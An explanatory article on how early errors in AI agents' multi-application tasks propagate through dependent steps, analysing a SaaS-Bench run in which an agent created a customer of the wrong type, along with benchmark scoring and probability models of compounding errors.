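# How early errors spread through dependent steps when AI agents work across several applications

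## Dependent steps and errors that raise no alarm

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions in software and reading the results. In a task with many steps, later steps use the results of earlier ones. For example, an invoice requires a customer record, and a payment requires an invoice. A mistake in an early result can therefore affect everything that builds on it. If the software accepts the mistaken result without showing an error, the agent may finish the remaining steps and report the task as done. The terms for describing this come partly from graph theory and partly from the engineering field of dependable computing.

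### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, gives it context (the text and images it receives at each call), carries out the actions the model outputs and ends the run. Some papers, including *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), count the harness as part of the agent.

*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), from Huawei's openJiuwen team, presents a harness in which the agent looks at the screen, decides on one action, carries it out and looks again. A run is one attempt at a task, and it stops when the model answers without calling for another action or uses up its budget of screen actions. The recorded sequence of thoughts, actions and observations is the trajectory.

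An agent can operate software through code, through an application programming interface (API, a channel by which one program sends requests to another) or through the graphical interface made for people. Creating a customer may take a single API request containing a name and an address. On the screen, the agent has to find the right button, click into each field, type and press save. Agents still use the screen because much software has no API. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), from the Qwen Team and Xlang Lab, describes an agent that works only through the screen, taking in screenshots and sending out mouse and keyboard events. The openJiuwen harness lets the model choose between a click and a typed command at every step.

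Office work tends to involve several programs because firms keep staff records, accounts and customer contacts in different places. To reimburse an expense, someone approves the claim in the personnel system, enters a bill and a payment in the accounting system, and logs the finished job in the customer relations system. This is one of the 106 tasks in *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs on 23 real open-source business applications. At least two applications are involved in 99 of the tasks, and three in 53. Shi, Li and colleagues favoured applications that combine well, so these shares reflect the benchmark's design and are weak evidence about office work in general. The tasks are also long. Claude Opus 4.6 took more than 100 steps on 72 of the 74 text-only tasks.

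### What depends on what

A small job in an accounting program might require an agent to create a customer, issue that customer two invoices (one for $400 and one for $600), record a $400 payment against the first, and check that the customer still owes $600.

A directed acyclic graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by arrows, in which no path along the arrows leads back to its starting node. In a dependency graph, the nodes are steps or their results, and an arrow runs from a result to each later step that uses it. For this job, arrows run from the customer to both invoices, from the first invoice to the payment, and from both invoices and the payment to the balance check. A node's ancestors are the nodes that have a path to it, and its descendants are the nodes it has a path to.

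| Step | Uses directly | Ancestors | Descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the customer | nothing earlier | none | both invoices, payment, balance check |
| Issue invoice 1 ($400) | customer | customer | payment, balance check |
| Issue invoice 2 ($600) | customer | customer | balance check |
| Record the payment | invoice 1 | customer, invoice 1 | balance check |
| Check the balance | both invoices, payment | all four other steps | none |

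Suppose the agent types $900 on the second invoice. The balance will be wrong, but the payment will still be right because it doesn't depend on the second invoice. If the agent attaches the work to the wrong customer, all four remaining steps will be wrong too. The customer record is a chokepoint, a step whose result many later steps depend on. Shi and colleagues call a test of this kind a chokepoint in a run where the agent had created a customer record of the wrong type.

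An arrow marks a route that an error can take but doesn't always take. A wrong digit in the customer's telephone number doesn't affect the invoices, because they use the customer's identity, not the telephone number. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a classic taxonomy, allows for both cases. In its strict, yes-or-no sense, one component depends on another if it can work correctly only when the other does. In its wider sense, dependence comes in degrees, from total dependence, where any failure of one component makes the other fail, to complete independence.

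The same graph can allow several orders of work. In the example, the customer must come first and the balance check last, but the three steps between them can run in three orders: invoice 1, invoice 2, payment; invoice 1, payment, invoice 2; or invoice 2, invoice 1, payment. In the second order, the payment comes just before invoice 2, but a mistake in the payment cannot affect that invoice because the invoice does not depend on it. So one step following another in a trajectory is weak evidence that it inherited an error from it.

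Shi and colleagues built this distinction into their quality control. Expert reviewers gave a task the lowest mark for dependency depth if its steps could run in any order, and the highest if data or decisions from earlier steps determined the inputs of later ones. They also flagged any task in which no data passed between applications, however many it used.

When the benchmark was built, a model drafted each task, its dependencies across applications and a list of reference steps. The agent under test receives the task description, the addresses of the applications and the login details, but not this graph. It has to work out from the wording and from what it finds on the screen that a payment belongs to an invoice and an invoice to a customer. Some of the arrows in the graph exist only as links between records in an application's database, which the agent cannot open.

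### Errors with and without a message

When a step fails, the model sometimes receives an error message. For example, the accounting server may stop responding while the agent is saving an invoice, and the harness eventually returns a timeout, which can be treated here as a crash. Or the server may be running but reject the agent's request, perhaps because it contains a field name that the program no longer recognises.

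A semantic error usually leaves no such trace. It is a result that the software accepts as valid but that is not what the task required. For example, if a firm has two customers with similar names and the agent picks the wrong one, the program saves a well-formed invoice to the wrong account.

"Semantic" describes what is wrong with the result, while a silent error is any error that produces no message or visible sign when the agent makes it. The two usually occur together, but not always. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* lists the hazard of keystrokes landing in the wrong window, which may fail silently without producing any accepted result. A semantic error can also come with a warning that the agent can ignore, such as when a program flags a possible duplicate customer.

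*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how much an explicit error message affects whether agents recognize a fault in their tools. The trials used 24 multi-step tasks and six models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended reasoning, and matched pairs from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. The test software injected one fault per trial, which could be a timeout, a missing tool, a call rejected for an unknown argument, or a result of the right type and shape with wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent. Agents treated the fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when they received an explicit error, compared with 58.8% when they received a plausible wrong value.

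Even the 58.8% figure somewhat overstates the agents' performance, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which Kraishan had injected nothing, though the environments produce some genuine errors of their own. The models were also small or old compared with the strongest of late 2026. The wrong values came from the tool, while the stored data stayed correct, so the experiment measures how well agents notice a bad value that reaches them from outside, not one they wrote themselves and believe to be right.

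In ordinary software, the standard defence against errors is to wrap a risky operation in a "try-catch" block. If the operation signals an exception, the program jumps to code that deals with it. A semantic error signals no exception, so that code never runs. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which lists 36 exception types drawn from 55 earlier studies of agents, argues that such static mechanisms cannot probe the reasoning that led an agent to act. The list has separate entries for a failed API call and for a mismatch in an API's meaning. It also covers broken dependencies between tasks and the propagation of errors, which suggests that the problem was well known by 2025 even if few had measured it.

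### Fault, error and failure

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech treats as interchangeable. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Identifying that cause takes judgement because one can nearly always trace it back to an earlier cause.

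In the accounting job, the agent confuses two similar names (the fault), the database now holds an invoice under the wrong customer (the error), and the client eventually receives a statement with the wrong balance (the failure). A long time may pass between the error and the failure with no sign of a problem. Avižienis and colleagues call an error detected if a message or signal indicates its presence, and latent if it is present but undetected. Many errors never cause a failure, because the system never needs the affected part of its state or because something overwrites it first. The two literatures use "silent failure" differently. In the 2004 taxonomy, it means that the system delivers nothing, while a wrong result that arrives without a warning is an "unsignaled" failure.

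The taxonomy also describes how errors spread. When an error inside component A reaches the point where A serves component B, A's service becomes incorrect. That failure is an external fault for B and causes a new error inside B. Errors spread the same way between steps in the dependency graph. The wrong customer record is an error in the first step's result and a fault for the invoice step, which may process the record correctly and still produce a wrong invoice.

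An inherited error is a wrong result of this kind, caused by using an earlier wrong result. The root error is the earliest uncorrected error from which a later failure follows. If an agent types $900, notices the mistake and changes it to $600, that mistake is not a root error because it does not affect the final state. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea to label failed runs in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*. Their root-cause step is the earliest action that the agent does not undo and without which the task could still have been solved from the state just before it. Wang and colleagues look instead for the earliest candidate fault whose consequences reach the final failure. That fault can occur earlier, in a plan or an assumption that the agent has not yet acted on.

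Classical methods protect stored data well against corrupted or malformed records, but they don't catch the misdirected invoice. A checksum, a short number computed from a file's contents, reveals whether the file has changed since someone computed it, and the invoice has not changed since the agent saved it. Database rules can require every invoice to have a date, a positive amount and an existing customer, and this one has all three. A backup would restore the same wrong invoice. According to Wang and colleagues, an agent may hold a stored item that is undamaged but false, because integrity checks test neither its source nor its meaning. Finding the error requires comparing the record with the task, which is a paragraph of English that the database does not contain.

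### What the agent can see

The agent might catch its own mistake if it could see the whole state of the system, but it sees only screenshots. Hu and colleagues formalize this by letting *s* be the full persistent state of the machine, including databases, files and the user interface. At step *i*, the agent receives a screenshot *oᵢ* = Ω(*sᵢ₋₁*), where Ω is the function that turns a state into a picture. Its action *aᵢ* then produces a new state *sᵢ* = T(*sᵢ₋₁*, *aᵢ*). A wrong action can therefore change something off the screen and go unnoticed until a later screenshot reveals it.

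Reading the screen more accurately does not fully solve this problem. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) point out in *StateAct* that different states can produce the same picture, so no model can always recover the state from the picture, however well it reads images. In their example, a spreadsheet cell displays a total, which may come from a formula or be a number that someone typed. Both look the same and are correct at first, but if one of the figures above the cell changes, only the formula updates. A later step can then use a wrong total from a cell that looked correct when the agent checked it. Rows may also be hidden or out of view. A person or an agent can usually discover such things by selecting the cell or scrolling, but this takes extra steps and they need a reason to look.

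An agent may also lose sight of its earlier steps, because each step adds a screenshot, images take up a lot of context, and many harnesses keep only the latest ones. The openJiuwen harness keeps three, and Hu and colleagues used 20 in their experiments. *Qwen-CUA* also allows at most 20. When the count goes over, its harness replaces the ten oldest with a fixed line of text, so on a long run the agent has between 11 and 20 recent images. On a task of more than 100 steps, the screenshot of the form in which the agent created the customer is gone long before the agent checks the balance.

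Qwen-CUA keeps the agent's reasoning and actions in context after dropping the screenshots, and the openJiuwen harness keeps command output and file contents in full. An agent that read a record with a typed command may therefore still have the evidence 50 steps later. An agent that worked from screenshots still has its note that it created the customer successfully, but no longer has the screenshot that might have contradicted it. The customer record is still in the database, and later steps keep using it. The agent can reopen the record, but it first needs a reason to doubt its note.

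## A case in full: one customer record of the wrong type

In one SaaS-Bench run, Claude Opus 4.6 created a customer record of the wrong type, noted that it had succeeded, and attached a client's invoices and payment to that record. Shi and colleagues, who published extracts from the run, present it as a cascade in which one early semantic error spoiled the work that depended on it. The run does contain such an error, but how much it spoiled is harder to say because part of the damage comes from how the benchmark awards points.

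### How SaaS-Bench awards points

Agents in SaaS-Bench work through a web browser. At each step the agent receives a screenshot and a text version of the page's elements, and it chooses among 22 actions, such as clicking, typing, scrolling and editing a file of notes. It cannot run its own code in the page. Every run of a task starts from the same state.

When the run ends, a script applies a set of checkpoints, each of which tests one part of the final state. One checkpoint might search the accounting database for a bill with a certain date, while another might use a language model to judge a written report. Each checkpoint *k* has a weight *wₖ*, and *cₖ* is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The checkpoint score is the share of the available points that the agent earned:

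checkpoint score = Σ *wₖcₖ* / Σ *wₖ*

The resolved score is stricter. It is 1 if every checkpoint passes and 0 otherwise.

In the results Shi and colleagues published in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest checkpoint score, 43.9%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were close behind, and every other model scored below 40%. No model fully resolved more than four of the 106 tasks (3.8%).

A gap of this kind can arise even when errors don't spread. A typical task has 10 to 20 checkpoints, and failing any one of them leaves the task unresolved. In the expense-reimbursement task, for example, one run earned 80% of the points, but the bill had the wrong date. If each checkpoint passed independently with probability *p*, the chance of passing all *N* would be *p^N*, which is small for large *N*.

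Shi and colleagues also found that agents did worse on more complex tasks, averaging 65% on tasks with six checkpoints or fewer and 27% on tasks with 18 or more. Within a task, all the models passed fewer of the late checkpoints than of the early ones. Inherited errors would cause this decline, but so would stopping early, and Shi and colleagues say that Claude Sonnet 4.6 often gave up prematurely. Tasks that involve more applications also tend to have more steps and more checkpoints, so the effects of these factors can't be separated in the averages.

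The very low rate of resolved tasks is partly due to this benchmark. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, fully solved 55.4% of the 184 tasks in *MyPCBench* (June 2026), with a partial score of 81.8%. Agents in *MyPCBench* could type commands as well as use the screen. Performance still fell sharply on tasks that spanned many applications. When tasks involved seven or more applications, only the Claude models and GPT-5.5 fully solved any, and GPT-5.5 fully solved 4.5%.

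Newer models are much better at office work on a screen. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved*, a December 2026 article from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, reports scores of 98% for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5. The models worked only from screenshots on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Those tasks involve editing office files, whereas SaaS-Bench requires linked records in separate business programs, so the 98% doesn't predict how the same models would score on SaaS-Bench.

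The gap between partial and full success has also persisted beyond the models of spring 2026. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a November benchmark of everyday digital tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol earned a rubric score of 78.4 on a sample of 25 tasks when it could operate a browser, but it passed only eight of them (32%). A pass requires a high overall score and a minimum mark on every component, so a run with a high overall score can fail because of one weak component.

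### The run, step by step

Task bof_032 concerns a client company called Arcturus Digital and a contact person named Elena Vasquez. The agent has to record the company and a deal in Twenty (a customer relations program), enter the client's finances in BigCapital (an accounting program), and set up an event in Pretix (a ticketing program) to celebrate a project milestone.

The BigCapital part is much like the small accounting job in the previous section, with one invoice for each of two project milestones. The agent also has to create two service items, a journal entry and a deferred-revenue account, which records money a firm has billed but not yet earned.

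BigCapital classifies each customer as an individual or a company. According to Shi and colleagues, the type depends on how the user fills in the names on the form. To create a company customer, the user should enter only the company's name and choose it from a list as the "display name". A user who enters a person's first and last names along with the company's name creates an individual customer.

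The agent reached this form at step 246. It entered "Elena" and "Vasquez" as the first and last names and "Arcturus Digital" as the company. This was reasonable, since the task mentioned both the person and the company. The agent then spent twelve steps struggling with the list of display names.

At step 258 the list finally opened, but it offered only "Elena Vasquez" and "Elena, Vasquez". The agent noted that the company field now appeared to be empty, which may be why the list contained no company name. It judged the step a partial success and planned to choose "Elena Vasquez", fill in the company name again and save. At step 259 it wrote that it had created the customer "Arcturus Digital".

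BigCapital had saved an individual named Elena Vasquez, with Arcturus Digital stored as an associated company. The program showed no error, because a person with an associated company is a valid customer. Before saving the form, the agent could have corrected the mistake by clearing two fields. Afterwards, its memory recorded that the customer "Arcturus Digital" existed, and it relied on that record when it created the service items, the account, the invoices, the payment and the journal entry.

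Fifty-two steps after saving the customer, at step 311, the agent opened a report of customer balances. The report listed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with a balance of $55,000, the amount the task called for. The agent took this as confirmation that the client had settled the first milestone invoice and still owed the second. It wrote in its memory that the BigCapital work was done and moved on to Pretix. The run ended at step 398.

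The $55,000 balance was good evidence that the amounts were right, but it was no evidence of the customer's type. A balance is the total of a customer's invoices minus the payments, so it is the same whether the customer is a company or a person, and whatever the customer's name is. Only the label in the report bore on the type, because it gave the person's name first and the company's in brackets.

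The label and the list of display names both contained clues to the error, so Shi and colleagues overstate slightly when they call it invisible during execution. But to use those clues, the agent had to know that BigCapital treats people and companies differently. Shi and colleagues conclude that agents need an explicit model of how an application's record types correspond to ordinary words such as "client" and "customer". Reopening the record and comparing it with the task would have been a better test than checking the balance, but an agent unaware of the distinction between people and companies might have read the same label and accepted the record again.

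More recent models would probably get through the form faster. Five that Artificial Analysis tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra, lost no points to mistakes in clicking, typing or saving. In an audit of seven models, however, Artificial Analysis attributed between 48% and 100% of each model's lost points to misreading the screen. Opus 4.6 had read every character of the label in the balance report correctly but misunderstood what the label meant. A test of whether agents copy values accurately may not catch that kind of mistake.

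### What the mistake cost

The task has 18 checkpoints worth 33 points, of which the agent earned 8, or 24.2%.

| Checkpoints | What the script looked for | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Company and contact person in Twenty | 4 | passed |
| 3 | Deal marked "Won" in Twenty | 2 | failed: marked "New" |
| 4 | Company marked as a favourite in Twenty | 1 | passed |
| 5–6 | Follow-up tasks in Twenty | 4 | failed: not found |
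| 7 | Customer Arcturus Digital in BigCapital | 1 | failed: not found |
| 8–9 | Service items and deferred-revenue account | 3 | passed |
| 10–12 | Invoices and payment | 6 | failed: not found |
| 14 | Customer balance of $55,000 | 3 | failed: balance of $0 |
| 13, 15–18 | Not itemised | 9 | failed |

The last row is a deduction, because Shi and colleagues' breakdown of the run omits five checkpoints. The listed checkpoints are worth 24 points, which leaves 9 for the other five. The agent earned none of those 9, since the checkpoints marked as passed account for all 8 of its points. Judging by the order of the work, checkpoint 13 probably tests the journal entry and checkpoints 15 to 18 the Pretix event.

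Checkpoint 7, the customer, is worth only 1 point, but Shi and colleagues count four failed checkpoints that depend on it. Three cover the invoices and payment and are worth 6 points together, and the fourth covers the balance and is worth 3. The wrong customer type therefore lost the agent 1 + 6 + 3 = 10 points, or 30% of the task, although the customer checkpoint itself accounts for just 3%.

By this count, 15 of the 25 points the agent lost had causes other than the wrong customer type. Six were for work in Twenty, where the agent left the deal at the wrong stage and the script found no follow-up tasks. A wrong customer type in BigCapital doesn't explain either problem. The other nine belong to the checkpoints missing from the breakdown. Even if creating the right customer had recovered all ten remaining points, the agent would have scored 18 out of 33, or 55%, and the task would still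 have been unresolved.

The figure of ten is also uncertain. It could be too low if checkpoint 13 tests the journal entry and the script looks for that entry under the customer's name. It could be too high because it assumes that the invoices and the payment would have passed if they had belonged to the right customer. The script found no such records, so it could not check their dates or line items. The correct balance suggests that the amounts were right, but it doesn't show whether the invoices had the right dates.

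Shi and colleagues write that the mistake invalidated the entire set of financial records. Their results contradict this, since the service items and the deferred-revenue account passed. An agent can create both without referring to any customer, so the dependency graph has no arrow from the customer record to either one. The mistake did not affect them, even though the agent created them after making it.

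### What an accountant would find

The balance checkpoint shows most clearly how far the score can differ from the books. The script reported a balance of $0 because it looked up a customer called Arcturus Digital, and BigCapital had no customer by that name. BigCapital's own report showed the correct balance, $55,000.

An accountant who opened BigCapital after the run would find two invoices, a payment and the expected amount outstanding. They would probably object that the invoices were made out to Elena Vasquez personally, when her company owed the money. That error carries over from the customer record to each invoice, and it could matter if the firm had to chase the debt or if the tax rules for companies and individuals differed. But the accountant would probably see one mistake in the customer record and try to correct it there. The script counted it five times, once for the customer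 and four times for records it could not find under the expected name.

The mistyped $900 invoice in the earlier example made the client's balance wrong. The wrong customer type in bof_032 instead gave the later records the wrong owner.

The script's approach has some merit, because other people and programs may also look the client up by name. If a colleague searched for a customer called Arcturus Digital, found nothing and created a new one, the firm's records for a single client would be split between two accounts. The benchmark ends too early to show whether the error would spread through the books in this way. Within the run, the inherited error is real but narrower than the score makes it look.

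A second round of scoring could separate the two effects. The script would find the customer record the agent created, perhaps by its email address, and then test the invoices, payment and balance attached to it. Checkpoints that now passed would have failed before only because the customer record was the wrong type, while any that still failed would point to a separate mistake, such as a wrong date.

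Scripts can also wrongly score a run as a failure. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs, the evaluator had rejected work it should have accepted, and in 4.7% the task was broken.

Neither problem seems to have affected the verdict on bof_032. Human experts had carried out every task by hand before Shi and colleagues added it to the benchmark, and three of the nine models on this task created the right kind of customer. The agent also left work undone in Twenty, so the run failed however the customer mistake is scored. The doubt is about how many points to deduct for one mistake, and an audit of pass-or-fail verdicts like that of Dong and colleagues would not reveal it.

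### The other eight models

Shi and colleagues correctly report that six of nine models failed to create Arcturus Digital as a company customer. They also say that the pattern is consistent across all the models they evaluated, which is incorrect because the six failed in different ways.

| Customer in BigCapital | Models, with points out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Company customer, as required | Qwen 3.6 Plus (10), GPT-5.4 (7), Gemini 3.1 Pro (6) |
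| Wrong kind of customer | Claude Opus 4.6 (8), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (5), DeepSeek V4 Pro (5) |
| No customer | Kimi K2.5 (3), Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro (2), MiniMax M2.7 (0) |

Only three models created the wrong kind of customer. Kimi K2.5 created the service items in BigCapital but no customer, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro got no further than the contact person in Twenty, and MiniMax M2.7 passed no checkpoints. A missing customer also prevents invoicing, but the error is visible because there is nothing to select on the invoice form. The silent error that Shi and colleagues describe therefore appears in three of the nine runs.

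GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both created the right customer but still scored lower than Opus 4.6, which did not. GPT-5.4 entered the wrong details on its invoices, and Gemini got only the second invoice right. Even Qwen 3.6 Plus, which had the highest score, earned less than a third of the points. The customer record was correct in these cases, so it could not have caused the later mistakes. This is another reason to doubt that Opus 4.6 would have earned all ten points if it had filled in the form properly.

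The table gives one score per model, and scores on this benchmark can vary widely between runs. On a task about a workplace grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0%, 21% and 68% in three runs from the same starting state. A second attempt at bof_032 might well have moved some models to another row. Newer models may fail more consistently. For four of the models Artificial Analysis tested, 29% to 54% of the losses came from items the model got wrong on every attempt.

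### When a record is missing

Checkpoints in SaaS-Bench fail most often because a record is missing. The script looks for a record such as an invoice, a file or a support ticket and doesn't find it. Wrong values and wrong statuses are less common. Shi and colleagues infer that agents often fail to reach or attempt the required operation, and that this is a bigger problem than doing an operation badly.

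The invoices in bof_032 are a counterexample. The script reported them as not found, but the agent had created them, and they were in the database under Elena Vasquez. A record reported as missing can therefore mean at least three things. The agent may never have tried to create it, may have been unable to because an earlier record did not exist, or may have created it where the script did not check. The second and third can involve an inherited error, but the first need not.

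Counting missing records is therefore not enough to determine how often errors spread from one step to another. Someone has to compare each failed checkpoint with the trajectory and the database, as Shi and colleagues did for this run.

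## What probability models predict

Probability models predict the pattern of scores that new errors and inherited errors would each produce. They suggest that inherited errors explain little of why agents so rarely complete a whole task, but much of why some runs go so badly.

### Independent checks

The simplest model, the *p^N* formula from the previous section, gives the chance that *N* independent checks all pass when each passes with probability *p*. If each of 12 checks passes 95% of the time, the chance that all of them pass is 0.95^12, or about 0.54. Shi and colleagues give this example and call the near-zero rates of fully solved tasks on their benchmark "a mathematical inevitability".

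The formula also works in reverse. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use it to find the number of steps *H* that a model can complete with probability *s*:

*H* ≈ ln *s* / ln *p*

A model that gets each step right with probability 0.99 has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 0.999, it has an even chance of completing about 693. A gain of less than one percentage point per step would barely show on a test of single steps, but it makes the number of steps the model can complete at even odds ten times as large.

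Real values of *p* are hard to find. *GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) reports one from a year-long pilot of a workflow system at three clinics. Each of the 8,728 runs made one measured call, which created an order in the clinic's health record system, and 97.08% of those calls succeeded. If a workflow needed 10 such calls and they failed independently, it would succeed 74% of the time, or 55% with 20 calls.

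Morris and colleagues warn that independence rarely holds strictly. An outage can make many calls fail together, while retries and human help can rescue a workflow, so the true rate may be higher or lower. The pilot also measured only one call per run, so it provides no data on compounding. It measured whether calls went through, not whether the orders were right, so an order for the wrong patient would have counted as a success. Most failures came from missing permissions or damaged patient records, which the system logged as errors.

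In the pilot, *p* also varied between clinics. The success rate was 98.96% at one clinic, 100% at another (which made only 102 calls) and 88.90% at the third. If each workflow stayed within one clinic and calls failed independently at that clinic's rate, 79% of workflows would complete ten calls and 68% would complete 20, averaged over all the runs. The pooled rate gives lower figures because it spreads the third clinic's failures across all workflows.

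This mixture also makes the failure rate appear to fall as a workflow proceeds, although no single workflow becomes more reliable. The chance of failure is 2.9% on the first call but 1.8% on the eleventh for workflows that get that far, because most of the third clinic's workflows have already failed. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the failure rate fitted to AI agents also falls as a task goes on, and warns against assuming a constant rate. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce that decline.

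The SaaS-Bench results don't fit a single *p* either. If Claude Opus 4.7 had passed each checkpoint with a probability of 43.9%, its overall score, it would have completed a task with ten checkpoints about once in 3,800 attempts. But it fully solved four of 106 tasks. Some tasks may have been much easier than others, or passing one checkpoint may have made passing the next more likely.

### What dependence changes

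In the run examined in the previous section, four checkpoints depended on the customer record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the root check in such a run passes with probability 0.9, and that each of its four dependent checks passes with probability 0.95 if the root check passed and always fails if it didn't.

All five checks then pass with probability 0.9 × 0.95^4, or about 0.73. Across all runs, the root passes 90% of the time and each dependent passes 85.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.95). Multiplying those five rates as if the checks were independent gives 0.9 × 0.855^4, or about 0.48, which is much too low even though each rate is correct.

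| Checks failed in a run | With dependence | Independent, same pass rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 48.1% |
| One | 15.4% | 38.0% |
| Two | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| Three or four | 0.04% | 2.0% |
| All five | 10.0% | 0.004% |

The average run passes 4.32 of the five checks in both columns, so an average checkpoint score doesn't reveal whether the steps are dependent. With dependence, fewer runs fail a check, but those that do fail 2.5 checks on average, compared with 1.3 without it.

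If errors stopped spreading, the four later checks would pass 95% of the time even when the root had failed. The average number of passed checks would rise from 4.32 to 4.70, but all five would still pass in only 73% of runs, because a run with a failed root has already failed one check. In this model, then, inherited errors reduce partial credit but have no effect on the rate of fully solved tasks.

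Dependence can also make complete success rarer than the independent formula predicts. An agent limited to a fixed number of steps may use so many getting an invoice right that it has too few left for the next application. Success on one check then makes success on another less likely.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open-weight models in 23,392 runs and found that some did worse on longer tasks than *p^N* predicts. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks. Treating a long task as four independent short ones gives a prediction of 33%, but the model solved 22.2%. They attribute such shortfalls to positive correlation between errors, since an agent that has made a mistake tends to persist in it.

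If the pass rates of individual steps stayed the same, positive correlation between steps would make complete success more common. An agent that persists in a mistake could have lower pass rates on later steps, but so could an agent facing harder steps in longer tasks, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. But by the same rule of four, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the formula predicts, though some of the differences are within the margin of error. Mistral Small 3.2 solved 62.6% of the long tasks, about twice the predicted 30%.

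### Transmission and masking

In the five-check example, a root error always makes the results that depend on it wrong. A less rigid model gives each arrow in the dependency graph a transmission probability *t*, the chance that a wrong result makes the next result wrong too.

Suppose a root error could corrupt four later results. If they form a chain, with each using only the one before, the error reaches the first with probability *t*, the second with probability *t*², and so on. The expected number of corrupted results, not counting the root, is *t* + *t*² + *t*³ + *t*⁴. If all four use the root directly, the expected number is 4*t*. At *t* = 0.9, this is about 3.1 for the chain and 3.6 for direct use, compared with about 0.9 and 2 at *t* = 0.5.

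The difference grows with the size of the task. The expected number of corrupted steps in a chain of any length never exceeds *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 9 when *t* is 0.9. The number of corrupted direct dependents has no such limit. At the same *t*, an error in a customer record with 100 invoices would corrupt 90 of them on average. A chokepoint is therefore more dangerous than an early step in a long chain if *t* is the same for both.

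Some results can also receive an error by more than one route. A balance check uses both invoices, so if both are wrong, the check is unaffected only when neither arrow transmits an error. At *t* = 0.9, the chance of that is 1%.

A step masks an error when it receives a bad input and still produces a correct result. The step may not use the part that is wrong, such as the mistyped telephone number in the earlier example. It may instead repair the input before using it, or have other evidence that points to the right answer.

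*MemDoctor* (2026) measured how much other evidence helps by distorting records in the memory of an agent built on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, then asking questions that depended on them. The failure rate rose by 68 percentage points when nothing else supported the right answer, but by only 10 when other records or saved images did. If we treat those increases as rough values of *t*, the same kind of error had a transmission probability of nearly 0.7 without supporting evidence and 0.1 with it.

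Masking may hide an error without removing it. In the same experiment, 80% of the distorted records were still in memory at the end of the dialogue, so a later question could bring them up.

A single *t* also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. In the SaaS-Bench run, the wrong customer type made the invoices wrong about who owed the money (*t* = 1) but not about how much was owed (*t* = 0). Treating the invoices' arrows as independent would also have been a mistake, because the invoices went wrong together by using the same faulty record.

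### Two channels

Errors can spread from one stored result to the next, as described so far, but also through the agent's own history, which it reads before each action. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates these two routes for an agent that assists with drug discovery. It represents the agent's state at time *t* (here a moment, not a probability) as *sₜ* = (*cₜ*, *Dₜ*). The context *cₜ* holds the request, the conversation and the agent's reasoning. The artifacts *Dₜ* are stored items such as protein identifiers and molecular structures.

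If *Dₜ* contains the wrong protein, every simulation that uses it is scientifically worthless, even if a new agent with no memory of the mistake runs it. If the error is only in *cₜ*, the stored data may be fine, but the agent may act on a false belief, for example by asking for a file that doesn't exist. Cao and colleagues say that errors accumulate multiplicatively in such work, but they did not measure this.

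The dependency graph describes only the stored-data channel. In the small accounting job, no arrow runs from the payment to the second invoice. But if the agent records the payment first, any mistake in that record will be in its context when it writes the invoice. An error in one step can therefore affect a later step even when no arrow connects them.

### Do errors in the context cause more errors?

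Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At every turn, it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model needs neither knowledge nor a plan, because the dictionary and the order of the words are given.

The five largest of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had a correct total in fewer than half of its runs. A constant *p* would have to be about 0.955 to produce that result, well below the near-perfect first-turn accuracy.

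A wrong total carries over into every later total, so accuracy could fall because of inherited errors alone. Sinha and colleagues therefore also measured turn accuracy, which counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Turn accuracy also fell, so the models were making new mistakes more often.

To separate the effect of a longer context from the effect of the mistakes in it, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still below its starting level, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

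Larger models handled long tasks better than smaller ones, but not earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which have over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce plausible continuations of text will continue an error-filled text with more errors.

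Qwen3 models with "thinking" enabled, which reason at length before answering, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. An agent in business software is less able to ignore its earlier steps. When it issues an invoice, for example, it has to attach it to the existing customer record.

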